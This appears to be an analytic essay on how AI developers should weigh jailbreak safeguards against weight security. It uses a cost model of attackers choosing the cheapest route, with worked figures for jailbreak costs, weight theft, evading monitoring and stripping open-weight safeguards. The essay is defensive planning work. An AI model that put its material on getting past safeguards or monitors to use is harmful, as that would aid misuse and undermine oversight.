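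### Models that nobody outside has used

Securing the weights becomes more important relative to stronger safeguards when a developer has a much stronger model that it hasn't released. Suppose a state steals such a model six months before its planned release, and open-weight models take another five months after that date to catch up. The state then has the model's capabilities for 11 months before they become freely available, instead of the five it would have had if it got access at release. Better classifiers for the public service wouldn't reduce the risk during the first six months, because no customers can use the model yet, let alone jailbreak it.

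A thief inside the company's network might also find valuable research. On 2 December, according to Faisal, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to the encryption that protects communications and finance. A state that stole those discoveries could potentially read encrypted messages it had already collected. Securing the weights is not enough to protect the discoveries, because a research result can fit in a short document. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for days would hardly delay the theft of a document.

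Securing the weights matters less for a widely released model whose abilities open-weight models already match. The developer still needs enough security to stop criminals, but moving from SL3 to SL5 would protect little that a state couldn't download. Stronger safeguards would at least make the developer's service harder to misuse, although a determined attacker could switch to an open-weight model.

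## How should the findings decide where effort goes?

A developer that knows how hard its safeguards are to break can compare this with how hard its weights are to steal and how easily attackers could use another model instead. In a simple model of the decision, each threat actor takes the easiest of these three routes that it can manage. Making one route harder then helps only until another becomes the easiest.

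### The iterated weakest link

In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a model of this kind for computer security in general. A defender protects an asset against many possible attacks. The attacker knows what each attack costs and uses the cheapest, as long as it is profitable. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only guess which attack is cheapest. After an attack, the defender can block that route, which makes the attacker move to the next-cheapest one.

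Fraud on British payment cards followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals changed tactics faster than the banks had foreseen. They copied British cards and withdrew money at foreign cash machines with weaker checks. Fraud in purchases made without the physical card, such as online orders, rose far above the banks' forecasts.

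An attacker who wants an AI model's help can jailbreak it, steal its weights or use another company's model. Developers find and block jailbreaks, so a long project may need several. The attacker's lowest cost is then

lowest cost = the smallest of n × b, t and n × r

Here n is the number of jailbreaks the project needs, b is the cost of finding one jailbreak for the developer's model, t is the cost of stealing the weights, and r is the cost of finding one jailbreak for the other company's model. The last term counts only if the other model can do the job. If the lowest cost exceeds the attacker's budget, the attacker has to give up.

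### Two attackers and three routes

Suppose a small group has $10,000 and needs help for ten weeks, while a state has $5 million and wants help for a year. Each jailbreak works for a week before it is blocked, so the group needs ten and the state needs 52. The developer then improves its safeguards, which raises the cost of a jailbreak from $300 to $50,000. These figures are illustrative, though $300 is close to the $278 FAR.AI spent per universal jailbreak it found for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

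| Route | Cost to the small group | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks at $300 each | $3,000 | $15,600 |
| Jailbreaks at $50,000 each | $500,000 | $2.6 million |
| Stealing the weights | Beyond its means | $2 million |
| Jailbreaks for the other company's model at $500 each | $5,000 | $26,000 |

The cheapest routes, and the best next investment, are then as follows:

| Situation | Small group | State | Best next investment |
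|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks | Safeguards |
| After it, if the other model can do the job | Other model | Other model | The other company's safeguards |
| After it, if the other model can't do the job | Gives up | Theft | Weight security |

Before the improvement, better weight security would achieve nothing against these two attackers, because both would use jailbreaks even if theft cost ten times as much.

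If the other company's model can do what the attacker needs, the improvement also achieves little. Jailbreaking the developer's model costs 167 times as much as before, but each attacker's costs rise by only two-thirds because they can switch to the other model. The developer would do more good by sharing its methods with the other company or supporting a common minimum standard.

If only the developer's own model can do the job, the improvement stops the small group, because a single jailbreak costs five times its budget. The state steals the weights for $2 million instead of spending $2.6 million on jailbreaks. Raising the cost of a jailbreak again, to $100,000, would not alone affect either attacker. Better weight security would make the state spend more, but only until theft cost $2.6 million, because above that the state would go back to jailbreaks. To make the state give up, the developer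 would have to raise the cost of theft above $5 million and the cost of a jailbreak above about $96,000.

If the developer took four weeks to block each jailbreak, the state would need only 13, costing $650,000 in total, and would have no reason to steal the weights. A developer that patches quickly may therefore need strong weight security sooner.

An open-weight model makes the third route much easier, because nobody can patch a copy that an attacker has already downloaded, so the attacker has to remove its safeguards only once. This takes little effort for small models, even when the developer has filtered the training data, but a forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that nobody has rigorously studied how the effort grows with the size of the model.

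### When is another test worth buying?

Red-teaming uses money and staff that could go into repairs. For deciding where effort should go, another test is worth running only if some possible result would change the developer's decision.

Suppose a developer has one team to assign for the next year. If its safeguards are weak, improving them would prevent $9 million of harm, and securing the weights would prevent none because attackers would keep using jailbreaks. If its safeguards are strong, securing the weights would prevent $3 million of harm, and improving the safeguards would prevent none. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the safeguards are weak. Securing the weights then prevents an expected $2.7 million of harm, compared with $0.9 million for improving the safeguards. The developer should secure the weights unless the chance of weak safeguards is above 25%.

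An expert campaign could raise it that far. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. A successful attack would raise the chance of weak safeguards from 10% to 50%, and the developer would switch. With the campaign, the expected harm prevented is

0.1 × 0.9 × $9 million + 0.9 × 0.9 × $3 million = $3.24 million

The first term covers the case where the safeguards are weak, the campaign breaks them and the team then improves them. The second covers the case where the safeguards are strong, they withstand the campaign and the team then secures the weights. The total is $540,000 more than without the campaign, so the developer should pay up to that amount to run it.

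A fixed set of 520 prompts would be worth far less, about $10,000 by the same calculation. If a weak safeguard fails on 0.1% of the prompts and a strong one on 0.05%, one failure would raise the probability that the safeguard is weak only to about 15%. Two failures would raise it to just over 25%, but even a weak safeguard would fail twice or more less than 10% of the time.

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change someone's odds, given a fixed testing budget, the "evidential ceiling". A developer can estimate it before paying for a test. In this example, the odds that the safeguards are weak must triple, from 1:9 to 1:3, before the choice changes. A test with a ceiling below three can't change this decision, though it may still find flaws that engineers can repair.

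By the same reasoning, if a cheap automated search already breaks a model, its developer should repair the safeguards before hiring experts to attack them. The developer already knows that the safeguards need work, and the expert in the *AI Security Leaderboard* mostly exploited weak points that random search had already exposed.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments use the results to focus limited testing budgets on the models and domains that most need scrutiny. The models that most need it aren't necessarily the ones with the worst scores. Another test of Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards would probably confirm what FAR.AI found, but an adaptive test of a model that passed could change a decision about where effort should go.

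### From finding to choice

The table applies the model to six common findings. The last column gives a fact that could overturn the recommendation.

| Finding | Where the next effort should go | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap universal jailbreak | Existing safeguards, starting with layers that other developers already use. Restrict access in the meantime if the model is dangerous enough | Can attackers get the same help from a freely available model? |
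| A narrow jailbreak without uplift | Routine retraining, with no transfer of staff | Does the technique give more help on harder tasks? |
| The same family of attacks keeps returning | A new safeguard design | Did earlier patches cover enough variations? |
| Many false positives | Clearer rules, retraining and looser limits for verified users | Do the safeguards still resist attack after the change? |
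| Strong testers find nothing | Weight security or another route that nobody has tested well | Would these testers have broken a weak safeguard? |
| Safeguards are harder to beat than weight security | Weight security | Will an open-weight model soon have the same abilities? |

Developers can confuse the first two findings because both begin with a model giving a forbidden answer. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift. A developer that reacts to the answer alone, without that measurement, may assign its best people to a jailbreak that helps nobody.

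In the cheapest-route model, a jailbreak gives no uplift if attackers can already get the same results elsewhere for almost nothing, so blocking it doesn't change anyone's lowest cost. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was of this kind. Anthropic still trained a new classifier for it and accepted more false positives, but it had reasons that the cheapest-route model leaves out, because it had suspended Fable 5 for all users to comply with the government's export controls.

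Anthropic now plans to respond to each jailbreak according to its score on a severity scale that the company is developing with partners. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Such a scale helps a developer decide how urgently to repair a safeguard, but the developer has to compare the other routes separately.

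### The route that is easiest to test

A developer that follows its red-team results may put too much effort into what red teams can measure. It can run thousands of jailbreak attempts in a week and calculate what a jailbreak costs, but it can't easily get a comparable figure for what a foreign intelligence service would have to spend to steal the weights. Stealing the weights may be cheaper, as Hacktron's takeover of two OpenAI employees' accounts suggests.

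Even within jailbreaking, testers favour attacks that are easy to repeat, which is why FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. It also tested the models only in written exchanges, not as agents that use tools, so its prices may not hold for an attacker who uses an agent to break in.

Cost estimates for different routes can also cover different expenses. FAR.AI's figures include only the charges for using a model, while an estimate for theft would probably include salaries, equipment and bribes. Chouldechova and colleagues set a condition of conceptual coherence for comparing attack success rates, and it should also apply to comparing the costs of two routes. One remedy is to give each route a cost range, however wide, and to treat the cost of an untested route as uncertain rather than high. In the example, if theft might cost the state anywhere from $500,000 to $20 million, a penetration test could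 be worth more than another jailbreak campaign.

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They argue that the many conference papers on red-teaming language models, taken together, don't pursue the right problems, and they propose three priorities.

The first is to test a product against a clear specification of what it should and shouldn't do, rather than against abstract ideas of bias or ethics. A writing tool for novelists may need to describe crimes that a mathematics tutor for children should avoid. Without a specification, testers can't tell whether an answer is a failure, so developers don't know whether to fix it.

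The second is to study realistic attackers. On a closed service, attackers can send only so many suspicious requests before the company closes their accounts or patches the flaw. Attackers who hold the weights can fine-tune the model, so a test that allows running the model but not retraining it underestimates them. Wang and colleagues also want researchers to put attacks that unfold over several messages ahead of single prompts, noting that models trained to resist single prompts remain highly vulnerable to longer conversations.

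The third is to test the whole system, including the monitoring, the staff and the users. Refusing every harmful request is critical only where one answer could cause enormous harm. For harm that builds up over many requests, a developer can review conversations afterwards, ban the users responsible and patch the weakness. If a small share of users sends most of the harmful requests, bans could prevent much of the harm. Red teams should therefore also test the monitoring by trying to finish a harmful task without anyone noticing.

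In the cheapest-route model, this monitoring affects n, the number of jailbreaks an attacker needs, because faster detection raises that number. A test that measures only b, the cost of finding one jailbreak, misses that benefit.

Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on scores. A team that tries only one jailbreak, which works, will report a 100% failure rate. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable.

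Some developers' tests in 2026 follow this advice more closely. Anthropic's automated attacker adapts over up to 400 calls, and OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread a task over several accounts. But OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 paid its main reward only for a single prompt in a fresh chat, and most of FAR.AI's attacks were single messages.

But the roadmap also argues that if every test follows the developer's own specification, a company with lax rules can pass easily while its product endangers the public. To assess the risk to society, researchers need a shared definition of harm. FAR.AI's common set of requests serves that purpose, so developers need both kinds of test.

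### People and time

The model treats effort as something a developer can move freely, but staff have different skills. Someone who trains classifiers usually can't redesign a data centre's network, and a network engineer can't judge an answer about virology. A developer therefore can't turn its safeguard researchers into security engineers within a month of a red-team finding. Computing power and money for contractors are easier to move. The model is probably more useful for planning next year's hiring and budgets than for assigning staff this month.

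Some routes also take much longer to close than others. Anthropic trained and released its Fable 5 patch in under three weeks, while protecting weights against states requires buildings and hardware that take years to plan. If a developer waits until theft is the easiest route before starting a three-year security project, theft will remain the easiest route for most of those three years.

Böhme and Moore simulate a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and is moderately unsure what each would cost. If the defender can invest only once, it does best with 12 defences. If it can add more later, it does better to start with nine and see which attacks occur. Attacks then occur in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53% because less money goes to stopping attacks that nobody would have tried.

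A defender who is very unsure and has only one chance to invest does best to invest in no defences, because the money would probably go to the wrong place. If the same defender could invest again later, they would start with seven defences.

This result depends on the defender being able to survive an attack. In the simulation, each attack costs the defender $25,000, and the asset is worth $1 million. A jailbreak is often similar, because the developer can block it and lose little. Stolen weights can't be recovered, so the developer has no later chance to protect them. Developers can therefore reasonably wait to see what attackers do before improving safeguards against limited harm, but not before protecting the weights of a very capable model. Böhme and Moore add that their model includes only the defender's own losses. A jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon would harm the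 public far more than the developer.

They also find that when defences need a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should build more of them at the start. This is another reason to start the slow work on weight security while jailbreaks are still the easiest route for attackers.

Attackers can wait as well. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch. An attacker who expects a jailbreak to work on future models may save it for a more capable one, at the risk that somebody else finds the same technique first. A developer that sees few attacks therefore can't conclude that jailbreaks are hard to find, and attackers could start using several saved ones at once if a model's abilities suddenly jump.

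### When rivals are weaker

In the worked example, a developer gained almost nothing from strong safeguards as long as attackers could use another company's model. The same reasoning could justify weaker safeguards. If jailbreaking the other model cost $500, a developer could let the cost of jailbreaking its own model fall from $50,000 to $5,000 without changing either attacker's choice.

In 2025, three companies' safety policies allowed their safeguards to depend on what other developers did, as Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would do this only if the overall risk didn't meaningfully increase, and it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it might lower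 its required safeguards in such a case, but would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

If every developer applied this reasoning, each could cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own. The weakest safeguards can also improve quickly, as Gemini's biology safeguards did within two months in 2026, and a developer that had lowered its own would then be the easiest target. A rival's weakness is a good reason to spend additional money elsewhere, but not to remove safeguards that already work.

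### What developers have moved so far

In the cases they have described, Anthropic and OpenAI moved more resources in response to new model abilities, incidents and government pressure than in response to ordinary red-team results. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff in the month before it released Fable 5, when it already knew how capable the model was but nobody outside the company had found a bypass. The added staff came from various other teams, which shows that a company can move some people quickly.

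When the government lifted its export controls on the model, Anthropic announced that, besides training the new classifier, it was opening a programme for reporting jailbreaks and creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised the government dedicated research teams, technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Most of this effort goes to finding and judging jailbreaks rather than to new kinds of safeguard.

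False positives led to a different shift, towards blocking fewer harmless queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. It has also started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to some of its models with looser biology safeguards.

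OpenAI made larger changes in response to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure environments. The company said these changes had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

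OpenAI also estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Anthropic's latest classifiers add only about 1%, but they have a narrower task. OpenAI's system examines whole sequences of actions and passes suspicious ones to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last.

This spending is meant to stop OpenAI's own models from causing harm during research, a danger that the cheapest-route model doesn't cover. Some of it may also protect the weights, because OpenAI is isolating its internal networks and reducing the permanent access rights that an intruder could exploit.

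In November, OpenAI said it planned another security sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack its systems. Two days later, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If so, OpenAI had some evidence of weak security, without needing a red team, years before these changes.

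Reorganisations are harder to interpret. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given its work to existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities all report to its head of safety. Neither account shows whether more or fewer people now do this work.
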